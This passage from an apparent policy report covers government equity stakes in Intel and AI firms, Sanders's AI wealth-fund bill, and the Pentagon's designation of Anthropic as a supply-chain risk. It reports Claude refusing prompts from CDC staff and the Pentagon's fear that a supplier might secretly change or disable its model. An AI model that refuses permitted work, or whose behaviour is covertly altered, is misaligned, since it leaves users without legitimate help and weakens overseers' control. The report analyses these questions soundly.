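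A company that becomes close to one president may also suffer under the next. Elizabeth Warren, a leading Democratic senator, has questioned Lutnick about the Intel deal. Before the November elections, Henrietta Treyz, co-founder of the research firm Veda Partners, told Rami and Griffin that she expected Democratic-run committees to summon executives. Intel can't easily present itself as a neutral supplier when one party's politicians see its largest shareholder as an opponent.

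### The case for owning shares

Taxpayers have done very well from Intel so far. At the August 2026 price of $95, the full 433.3 million shares were worth about $41 billion, compared with the $8.9 billion the government had promised. A grant would have produced factories and perhaps more tax revenue, but no shares to sell. It seems fair that people who share a company's risks should also share its profits.

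Some of the gain came from the boom in AI chips, and some may have come from investors expecting more government favours, which could disappear quickly. Shares in MP Materials, which runs the only American rare-earth mine, rose by more than 150% in the five weeks after the Pentagon invested, then lost nearly 27% over the next year. Trilogy's shares rose from $2.09 to $10.60 within days but had fallen to $3.62 by late August 2026.

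CSIS also argues that the state can be more patient than private investors. A chip factory takes years to build and may never earn much, and China supports competitors that can sell at a loss. Over 90% of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths and restricted their export twice in 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Government Invests* links those restrictions to a rush of American deals with mining companies.

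This is a good argument for spending public money on chips and minerals, but a weaker one for taking shares, because grants, loans and guaranteed orders can also get factories built. The government bought its Intel shares mostly with money that Congress had already provided, so the deal added little to what the country was spending on chips. Under the old grant contracts, every company with an award above $150 million had to share unusually high profits with taxpayers. Because that rule was published before anyone applied, it gave officials much less room to demand something extra from a particular chief executive.

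Paisner's lawsuit may decide whether the government could lawfully take the shares. He argues that the CHIPS Act allows grants and loan guarantees but does not mention ownership. Lutnick replies that federal law authorised the deal and that it helps national defence. If Paisner wins, the Commerce Department's other CHIPS Act investments, including those in IBM and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, would also be in doubt. Intel's board signed within days, though the company's own filing warned that a court or Congress might find the transaction void. The challenge came instead from Paisner, a shareholder who, unlike Intel, had no factories to protect.

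### A share of OpenAI

Frontier AI companies have no comparable grants for the government to convert, but OpenAI has offered shares anyway. In April 2026 it proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen, including those with no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of the company. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the offer at 1% to 5% and reports that the two sides had been discussing it for over a year. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants the other leading developers to give 5% as well.

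Trump liked the idea of a government stake in AI companies. On 5 June he told reporters that Americans could have a "partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He named OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI as possible partners. Later that month he predicted that a stake would make the American people rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*).

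At a valuation of $852 billion, 5% of OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. If a fund paid out 5% of that value every year, each person would get about $6 a year. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may soon be worth trillions, but the payments would have to grow enormously before they could replace anyone's wages.

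The same stake would give the government a financial interest in how it regulates OpenAI. A safety rule that cut the company's value by 10% would cost the government $4.3 billion on paper. The White House was already deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, so the government would be judging the safety of products sold by a company it partly owned.

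A 5% stake in OpenAI would give the government a financial reason to favor OpenAI over its competitors, unlike the 21% tax on corporate profits, which applies to them all. The government stands to gain much more from OpenAI's success through that tax than through the stake. But suppose a new safety rule moves $85 billion of value from OpenAI to a more careful rival. Future tax revenue would stay about the same, while a government that owned 5% of OpenAI and none of its rival would lose $4.3 billion. That is tiny compared with a federal budget of about $7 trillion, but officials who had promoted the investment would have to explain a visible loss, whereas nobody publishes a daily price for future taxes.

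Altman's plan for every leading company to contribute would reduce this problem. If the government owned 5% of both companies, it would lose nothing when value moved from one to the other. It would still lose from any rule that made the whole industry less profitable, and it would have a reason to protect the existing leaders from newcomers whose shares it did not own. A strategist at a smaller computing company told Axios that a stake would be a government stamp of approval, at a time when many developers already struggle to get chips.

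Other critics doubt the motive. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favour with the administration. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the AI companies may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making profits. Altman could have several motives, and the gift could benefit the public even if he hopes for something in return. But an administration that accepted the shares would find it harder to treat OpenAI as it treats other companies.

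David Sacks, who was the White House's chief adviser on AI until shortly before Trump's June remarks, had publicly cautioned against such stakes. According to Axios, he objected partly as a libertarian and partly because of what Democrats might do with the shares once they were in power. The second concern applies to both parties, since Trump might leave OpenAI's managers alone, but his successor would inherit the shares and might interfere.

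Anthropic took no part in the talks, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). It has shown interest in similar ideas, including a sovereign wealth fund and investment accounts for every citizen, with priority for people whose jobs AI might replace, so its absence does not mean that it opposes sharing AI wealth. But if the other leading companies donated shares, Anthropic could find it difficult to refuse, even though the gift would be voluntary. Its refusal would be very noticeable, and the Pentagon had already declared it a supply-chain risk after an earlier refusal.

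In July the talks were still at a very early stage, and Axios expected that any deal with the AI companies would need an act of Congress. By early December 2026 no frontier AI company had announced that it had transferred shares to the government.

### Half of every AI company

Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, wants the government to take far larger stakes. On 18 June 2026 he published the text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill. It would impose a one-time tax on AI companies, which they would pay in new shares until the government owned 50% of each company. They would also owe the government shares whenever they issued more to investors or employees. The tax would apply to any company with over $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI chips, advanced robots or large AI models.

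The bill would require companies with other businesses to split off their AI work within 90 days. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would probably have to break up, which makes the bill a major antitrust measure as well as a tax. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) makes a libertarian criticism of the bill, that it would create an entirely new system of regulation for the technology industry.

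Bernie Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The fund could spend 5% of its value each year on payments to the public and on services such as health care and housing. At $7 trillion, that is $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 per American. The $1,000 a month in Reason's headline would require a fund about 12 times as large.

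It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Under the bill, payments must not require the fund to sell its shares, so it would depend on dividends. Fast-growing AI companies tend to spend their money on chips instead. To pay out 5% a year, the fund's managers would have to press the companies for cash. That might slow AI development, which Sanders would welcome, but the companies might also spend less on safety research.

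A seven-member commission would vote the shares and appoint as many directors as the fund's half of the votes allowed. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial soundness, even when this reduced profits. The commission would usually decide shareholder votes, despite holding exactly half rather than a majority, because the other shareholders rarely all vote the same way.

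The bill is meant to keep the commission independent of the president, who could dismiss members only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. Members would serve five-year terms, and at most four could belong to the same party. They could not own shares in AI companies, or work for one within five years of leaving. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter and could not use its shares to coordinate competing companies.

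These protections have gaps. The president would choose every member from lists that the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House draw up, so a party that held the presidency and both chambers could fill the commission with its allies and a few sympathetic outsiders. Since 2020, the Supreme Court has also struck down similar limits on dismissing the heads of two single-director agencies, and a president might well challenge these limits too.

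Sanders wants the public to control AI companies as well as share their profits. He argues that people need to be able to slow AI down, and that a few billionaires should not make such decisions alone. His fund would give the public a strong check on those billionaires, but the companies would find it very hard to refuse the commission anything. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

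### Sharing profits without sharing control

Several funds give the public a share of an industry's wealth without putting officials on company boards. Alaska, for example, has paid part of its oil revenue into a fund for 50 years without having to own an oil company. The fund invests in companies around the world and pays every resident a yearly dividend, which was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. However, the size of the dividend has become one of the main issues in Alaskan elections.

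Norway's oil fund invests widely but buys only foreign assets, which keeps Norwegian ministers from regulating a company while worrying about its share price. The central bank manages the fund and publishes how it votes at company meetings. The United States couldn't easily copy the foreign-only rule for AI, because most of the leading companies are American, and a fund that avoided them would miss the profits it was meant to share.

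| Design | What the public gets | Who votes the shares | Dependence on a few companies' share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel stake | Gains from one company | Commerce, which must usually follow Intel's board | Very high |
| 5% of each leading AI company | Gains from a handful of companies | Undecided | High |
| Sanders's fund | Up to 5% of its value each year | A public commission | High |
| Alaska's fund | A yearly dividend | A state corporation | Low |
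| Norway's fund | Money for the national budget | The central bank | Low |

Non-voting shares would remove the most direct form of control. During the 2008 financial crisis, the US Treasury bought mostly non-voting shares in several hundred banks. It still attached conditions, such as limits on executive pay, and large banks hurried to repay the money in 2009 partly to escape them. The right to buy back their shares was therefore an important protection. The terms Intel published include no such right.

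Independent trustees can keep voting rights away from politicians when a stake is too large to leave without votes. In 2009 three trustees took charge of the US government's stake of nearly 80% in the insurer AIG. They had a duty to act in taxpayers' interest, and officials could not simply instruct them how to vote. But AIG also owed the government tens of billions of dollars, so the trustees could not make the company independent of the government.

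Spreading the money across more companies would reduce the government's interest in OpenAI's share price, which none of these voting arrangements does. If the government sold its $42.6 billion of OpenAI shares and bought a fund in which OpenAI made up 1%, a safety rule that cut OpenAI's value by 10% would cost it about $43 million instead of $4.3 billion. The public would gain less if OpenAI became the most valuable company in the world, but it would lose less if OpenAI failed. A tax on AI profits, charged at the same rate to every company, could pay for such a fund from the start, so no chief executive would need to offer the president a gift.

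A diversified fund of this kind would make the public's money much less dependent on the fortunes of particular companies. It would not have protected Lip-Bu Tan, since the government owned no shares in Intel when the president called for his resignation.

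## Can an AI company that supplies the military refuse its government?

In March 2026, the US government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model, Claude, for two purposes. The government had power over Anthropic, despite owning no shares in it, because it was a customer and could influence many of the company's other customers. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government's response was lawful, and the documents from those cases are the best evidence so far of what an American AI company loses by refusing the military.

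### How military work ties both sides

In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. These were small sums for such companies. Anthropic's two-year agreement could bring in at most about $100 million a year, or about 0.3% of its annual revenue at the rate it was earning in the first half of 2026. Google had expected a similar share of Alphabet's revenue from Project Maven.

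But military work creates ties that don't appear in the revenue figures. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). A company that stops working for the military loses most of the benefit of such a clearance. The Pentagon, in turn, may have to wait for a new supplier to go through the same vetting before giving it secret work.

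AI models also usually reach classified systems inside other companies' products. In November 2024 Anthropic began offering Claude to defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, and Amazon's cloud business. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through partners like these. Once Palantir has built a product around Claude and analysts have learned to use it, changing the model means rebuilding and retesting the product, which is a serious inconvenience but much easier than replacing HII's shipyard. When the Pentagon decided to remove Claude, it allowed 180 days.

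In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels, to give part-time advice in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, who used to run research at OpenAI. The arrangement gives the Army expertise it could not easily hire, and gives the executives' companies colleagues who know what the Army wants. It might also make it more awkward for those companies to turn the Army down.

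### Service as a duty

Alexander Karp, Palantir's chief executive, and Nicholas Zamiska, its head of corporate affairs, think technology companies should do military work. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), they argue that Silicon Valley owes its existence to the American state. Military and other public money paid for much of the early research on computers, chips and the internet, and the armed forces still protect the country where engineers get rich. They complain that, despite this support, many of the best engineers have worked on photo-sharing apps and online advertising.

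Karp and Zamiska also argue on grounds of deterrence that AI weapons may matter as much in this century as nuclear weapons did in the last, and that America's rivals will not wait for its engineers to overcome their doubts. They are happy for the public to debate whether a war is right, but they want engineers to equip the soldiers whom the country sends to fight it. They criticise the Google employees who opposed Project Maven because, in their view, those employees enjoyed the army's protection while refusing to help it.

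Karp has a commercial interest in this view, since more than half of Palantir's revenue in 2024 came from governments, but he may still be right. However, every American company owes the debt he describes to some extent, and companies normally repay it through taxes. A general duty to help defend the country also does not determine which jobs a company must accept, or on what terms.

Anthropic had already accepted most of what Karp and Zamiska ask for. By January 2026 its terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The dispute was about whether a company willing to supply the military may attach conditions.

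### Two limits and an ultimatum

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on how it could use the model. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In lethal autonomous warfare, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Claude might identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and fire, all without a human.

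Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to decide whom to kill, and he worried that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can buy some personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Human analysts could never read all of it, but an AI model might combine it into a profile of almost everybody in the country. Amodei also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found these limits unacceptable.

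On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI. The clause lets the government use a supplier's AI for anything the law permits, even uses the supplier prohibits. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause.

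Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon or its affiliates. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to fill orders for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. He was therefore threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to the armed forces or as essential to them.

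Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and within days the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Pentagon components to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. The label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

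Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the negotiations, also wrote the risk assessment behind the designation, and in it he called Anthropic a hostile party. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

### What the other suppliers accepted

The Pentagon quickly found replacements. xAI had agreed to lawful use without further limits before Hegseth's deadline. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified systems within hours of Anthropic's punishment. The agreement allowed all lawful uses, but OpenAI said it also ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control.

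OpenAI's restriction on weapons depends on the government's rules, whereas Anthropic wanted its limits to apply even to uses that the law allowed. This could matter because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not ban such weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. OpenAI answered that its contract referred to the rules as they stood at the time. Within days it also added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

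Amodei, whose company had just lost the Pentagon as a customer to OpenAI, told his employees that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". He had a point about enforcement, because an outsider cannot check how the Pentagon uses a model on a classified network. Anthropic's limits had the same weakness. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the two cases, found that they were purely contractual. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

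Google's agreement in the spring reportedly said that its models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions. So the Pentagon was willing to address both subjects in its contracts, as long as the supplier did not have the final say.

xAI signed before the government punished Anthropic, so the punishment can't have been its reason. OpenAI and Google signed afterwards, when everyone in the industry knew what had happened to the company that refused.

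### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws. Congress gave the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, sole power to hear challenges under one of them, so Anthropic had to sue there as well as in San Francisco. It won the first case on 27 August and lost the second on 25 September.

| | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Result | For Anthropic on most of its claims | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
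| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, from 2018 |
| Who might create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously add functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Must they mean harm? | Yes | No |
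| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly because Anthropic criticised it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | The government should have given it first | The government could give it afterwards |

Judge Lin found the government's evidence very thin. It consisted of Michael's four-page memo, in which he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon is running it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new model before using it. The government did not dispute this, but argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version.

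Judge Lin answered that any software supplier could do that, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Only the Pentagon's loss of trust set Anthropic apart, and Michael had tied this loss partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two limits had been in force for two years, and no one at the Pentagon had recorded a concern about supply-chain risk in that time. Judge Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for constitutionally protected speech.

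Judge Lin also pointed to what the government did next. In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, which had uses in cybersecurity, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to use it. An intelligence agency would be unlikely to install software from a company that it really suspected of sabotage. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

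In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that they took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant it. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude to deny users some of its functions, because it trains Claude to decline certain tasks. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

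The majority relied on two kinds of incident. In one kind, which had happened more than once, Claude's restrictions stopped it from doing what government users asked. The example the government cited most in San Francisco involved staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the public health agency. They used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of their prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

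The other incident followed the American operation on 3 January that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in it, and Michael wrote that this raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

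Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She noted that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that Congress meant deceptive and intentionally subversive acts, not a company openly enforcing the terms of its contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat too.

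The majority can point out that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, when it could have copied "an adversary" from the older law. But the majority's reading is broad. OpenAI and Google also train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with biological weapons, and this too looks like manipulating a product to deny a function. If nearly every AI company fits the definition, a defence secretary has wide discretion over which to exclude, as long as the secretary can also show that the exclusion is necessary for national security.

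The two rulings conflict less than the results suggest. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in the older law. The court also reviewed only the exclusion from Pentagon supply chains, while Judge Lin also considered Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott. The government conceded that no law allowed the boycott.

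They disagree about why the Pentagon acted, and both may be partly right. The Pentagon would probably have dropped Anthropic even if the company had refused quietly, because Hegseth had already ordered that every contract contain the clause. But his announcement on social media that every military contractor must cut all ties with the company is much harder to explain without the public quarrel.

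On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing on 16 November. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the panel put its September decision on hold. The delay makes little practical difference to Anthropic, because in April the same three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case, describing the company's potential loss as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

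### Who should decide how a war is fought?

The government's best argument is that if a supplier can rule out a lawful operation, it takes a share of a decision that belongs to elected officials. Elon Musk had that kind of power over Ukraine through Starlink. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a war, but neither can remove Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A Pentagon that could not fight without Anthropic's approval would no longer be independent of private wealth.

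Limits that sound clear in a contract can also be unclear in practice. An intelligence unit searching millions of intercepted messages for a foreign spy will probably come across some from Americans. Its commander might think this obviously lawful, while a cautious company might call it mass surveillance. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, it is an alarming way to run a military operation, even if the people who answer the phone are sensible. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in military decisions beyond the limits.

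AI also differs from most military equipment in that its maker keeps changing it. A company can't alter how a tank behaves in battle after delivering it, but Anthropic regularly trains new versions of Claude, and each may differ from the last in what it refuses to do. The Pentagon could keep an old version, but it would fall behind, and the D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." Testing can't rule out an unexpected refusal, because nobody can try every situation that might arise in a war. Judge Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

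Ending Anthropic's own contract would not have removed Claude from the products of Palantir and other contractors. Hegseth could have examined each use separately, but the D.C. Circuit accepted that this would be slow and uncertain and that he could choose to end all the uses at once. This is a reasonable argument for an order that covers subcontractors, at least for software that soldiers depend on.

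These are strong reasons for the Pentagon to avoid a supplier whose conditions it dislikes, but weaker reasons to treat that supplier as a threat. Retraining affects the models of OpenAI, Google and xAI just as much, and an "any lawful use" clause does not make a new model's behaviour easier to predict. A company that intended to sabotage the Pentagon would also have good reason to keep its objections secret.

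The democratic argument also assumes that the law sets adequate limits on the executive branch. In secret programmes the government's own lawyers often decide what is lawful, and a court may never review their decision. Weber thought separate hierarchies protect people because each can obstruct the others, and a company that declines to help with domestic surveillance obstructs the state in a small way. Nobody elected the company, so its refusal would be a poor substitute for a law on AI surveillance. But Anthropic could not block the Pentagon, since three other companies were ready to supply it.

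### The price of refusing

Almost everybody in the dispute accepts that the Pentagon may buy its AI elsewhere. Judge Lin wrote that it is free to choose its supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief on the government's side in Washington, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. But he agrees that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The two sides disagree about whether the government may do more to a company that refuses than end its contract.

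Anthropic stood to lose up to $100 million a year from the contract. It estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the contract's maximum annual value. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration.

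Judge Lin suspended most of these measures in March and later struck them down. The surviving designation is much narrower. It applies only to Pentagon purchases, according to Mayer Brown (2026), although the standard contract clause extends the ban to every subcontractor. A company that makes parts for fighter aircraft can still use Claude for its civilian products.

A military contractor may decide that using Claude only for its other work is not worth the trouble. It would have to keep Claude out of its military work and be able to prove that it had, which is difficult if the same engineers write code for both. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome suggest contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Anthropic could therefore lose business that the designation does not legally cover.

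The risk of such losses could influence companies that the government never punishes, so a government may need to carry out such a threat only once. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company would lose a contract worth $100 million a year if it refused a demand. If that were its only loss, refusing would cost it $100 million in the first year. If refusing also carried a 10% chance of losing $2 billion in other business, the expected cost would be $300 million.

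Contractors could also become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. The public would then hear less about what the military wants to do with AI. If Anthropic had settled or left quietly, few people would have known that the Pentagon was asking AI companies to drop their limits on domestic surveillance.

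Anthropic has refused without being ruined. Its revenue kept growing after the dispute, though Judge Lin gave the spring growth little weight as evidence because her injunction was already protecting the company. Anthropic had thousands of other large customers. It could also go to court, which Jack Ma could not do when China's regulators stopped Ant Group's listing. A young company that sold most of its AI through defence contractors probably could not have held out for the months Anthropic waited for Judge Lin's final ruling.

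### Releases and exports

The government can also restrict AI companies' sales to civilian customers. In 2026 it delayed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 and temporarily banned exports of Anthropic's models. Officials may have good reasons for such restrictions. A model that can break into well-defended computer systems is dangerous in the wrong hands, and many safety researchers recommend that governments check such models before release.

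But a delay can be very expensive. OpenAI's computing commitments for the year come to nearly $1 billion a week, which it has to pay whether or not its newest model is on sale. Its older models still bring in money to offset some of that, but a single week's computing costs almost five times the maximum value of its 2025 Pentagon agreement. The cost of an export ban is harder to estimate, but a ban cuts a company off from foreign customers, who have no part in a dispute over American military contracts.

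OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, but it still had a release delayed. A delay or an export ban can make companies more cautious even if it isn't a punishment. A company that expects to need official approval for its next model has a reason to avoid a quarrel with the Pentagon now, especially if officials can decide each case without published criteria or a deadline. It could survive losing a $200 million contract far more easily than a long delay to the model its revenue depends on.

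## What happens when AI wealth enters government?

Officials punished Anthropic and delayed an OpenAI model, but the people who own and run AI companies can also influence officials. Some take government posts, and many fund election campaigns. A few run businesses that the government would struggle to replace. Walzer objected to people using money to buy office, and Elon Musk's months in government come close to that.

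### Musk's government job

On his first day back in office, Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team for cutting federal spending, which Musk ran in practice. Porter (2026) writes in *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk’s Election Failure Revealed* that the roughly $290 million Musk spent on the 2024 election helped him get the job. Trump may have wanted him anyway, since Musk was famous for cutting costs at his own companies.

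Musk was able to stay in charge of xAI, SpaceX and Tesla because he was a "special government employee", a category for temporary advisers, who may work up to 130 days a year and keep their private businesses. The criminal law on conflicts of interest still applied to him, but the White House said he would excuse himself if he came across a conflict, which left him to judge first whether he had one.

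Some agencies the administration cut also oversaw Musk's companies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, would have supervised the payment service that his social network X was planning. In February 2025 Musk posted "CFPB RIP", and within days the bureau's new head told its staff to stop work. Republicans had wanted to close the bureau for more than a decade, so it would probably have been cut back even without Musk, and it is hard to say how much his plans for X mattered.

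DOGE's staff also gained access to government databases. A federal judge temporarily barred them from the Treasury's payment systems, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court let them see Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. In January 2026 the government admitted in court that DOGE staff had shared Social Security data through an unapproved outside server. Reuters reported in May 2025 that DOGE was using a version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to analyse government data.

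Bremmer suggests that confidential records may be going into xAI's models, but he offers no evidence. The suspicion is hard to dispel because the same man led both organisations and outsiders could not see what either did with the data.

### David Sacks's waivers

Trump chose David Sacks, a venture capitalist, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024. Sacks served as an unpaid special government employee. The law forbids officials to work on matters that affect their own finances, but the government can waive the rule if it finds an official's interest too small to affect his work. Sacks got one waiver for crypto and another for AI.

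The crypto waiver, which The Lever obtained, covers "particular matters of general applicability", so Sacks could work on rules for the whole industry, but not on a contract or investigation involving one company in which he had a stake. This distinction is sensible for an official who owns shares in one or two companies, but it gives much less protection when he has invested across an industry, because a favourable general rule may be worth more to him than any single contract.

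Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings so that he could take the job, and at least $85 million of that was his own (Weiss, 2025, *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*). But he kept hundreds of technology investments, according to *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (New York Times, 2025). His filings list many of these as hardware or software companies, although the companies advertise themselves as AI businesses.

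The waivers described Sacks's remaining interests as "not so substantial" as to influence him. Suppose an official worth $500 million keeps 1% of it in AI start-ups, and a new policy triples their value. He gains $10 million, which is small beside his fortune but more than most people earn in a lifetime. Whether such a gain could sway an official is a matter of judgement, which the White House made itself in Sacks's case.

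It was also difficult for anyone else to check. *New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role* notes that Sacks's public filings do not give the remaining value of his AI and crypto investments, or the dates of his sales. A Senate Banking Committee letter stated that nobody could verify the crypto waiver's claims because his full disclosure form was not public. Kathleen Clark, a law professor who specialises in government ethics, read the waiver and called it "graft".

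Sacks denies a conflict of interest. His spokeswoman told the Times that he had followed the rules for special government employees, that the Office of Government Ethics had decided which kinds of AI investment he must sell, and that government service had cost him money. All of this could be true. He was also open about his views on regulation, and Trump shared them, so it is hard to attribute any particular policy to his investments. A government that refused to employ anyone with money in AI would lose many of the people who understand the industry. These are good reasons to let someone like Sacks serve, but they don't justify keeping the value of his investments secret.

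In a September 2025 letter, Senator Warren's office (2025) asked whether he had already worked more than 130 days, the limit for his role. According to AI Directory, he gave up the formal role when he reached that limit. He had held it for more than a year by then, which was possible because the limit counts only days worked.

### Two camps in the midterms

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections. Most of this money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates they support. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

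Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national set of rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, jointly gave the same amount. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million, partly because OpenAI staff revolted.

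Public First wants stronger safeguards. In February, Anthropic announced $20 million for a related nonprofit, Public First Action (WYSU, 2026). Anthropic stipulated that its money must not be spent on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The condition is weaker than it seems, because the group can use Anthropic's money for its other work and spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to Public First.

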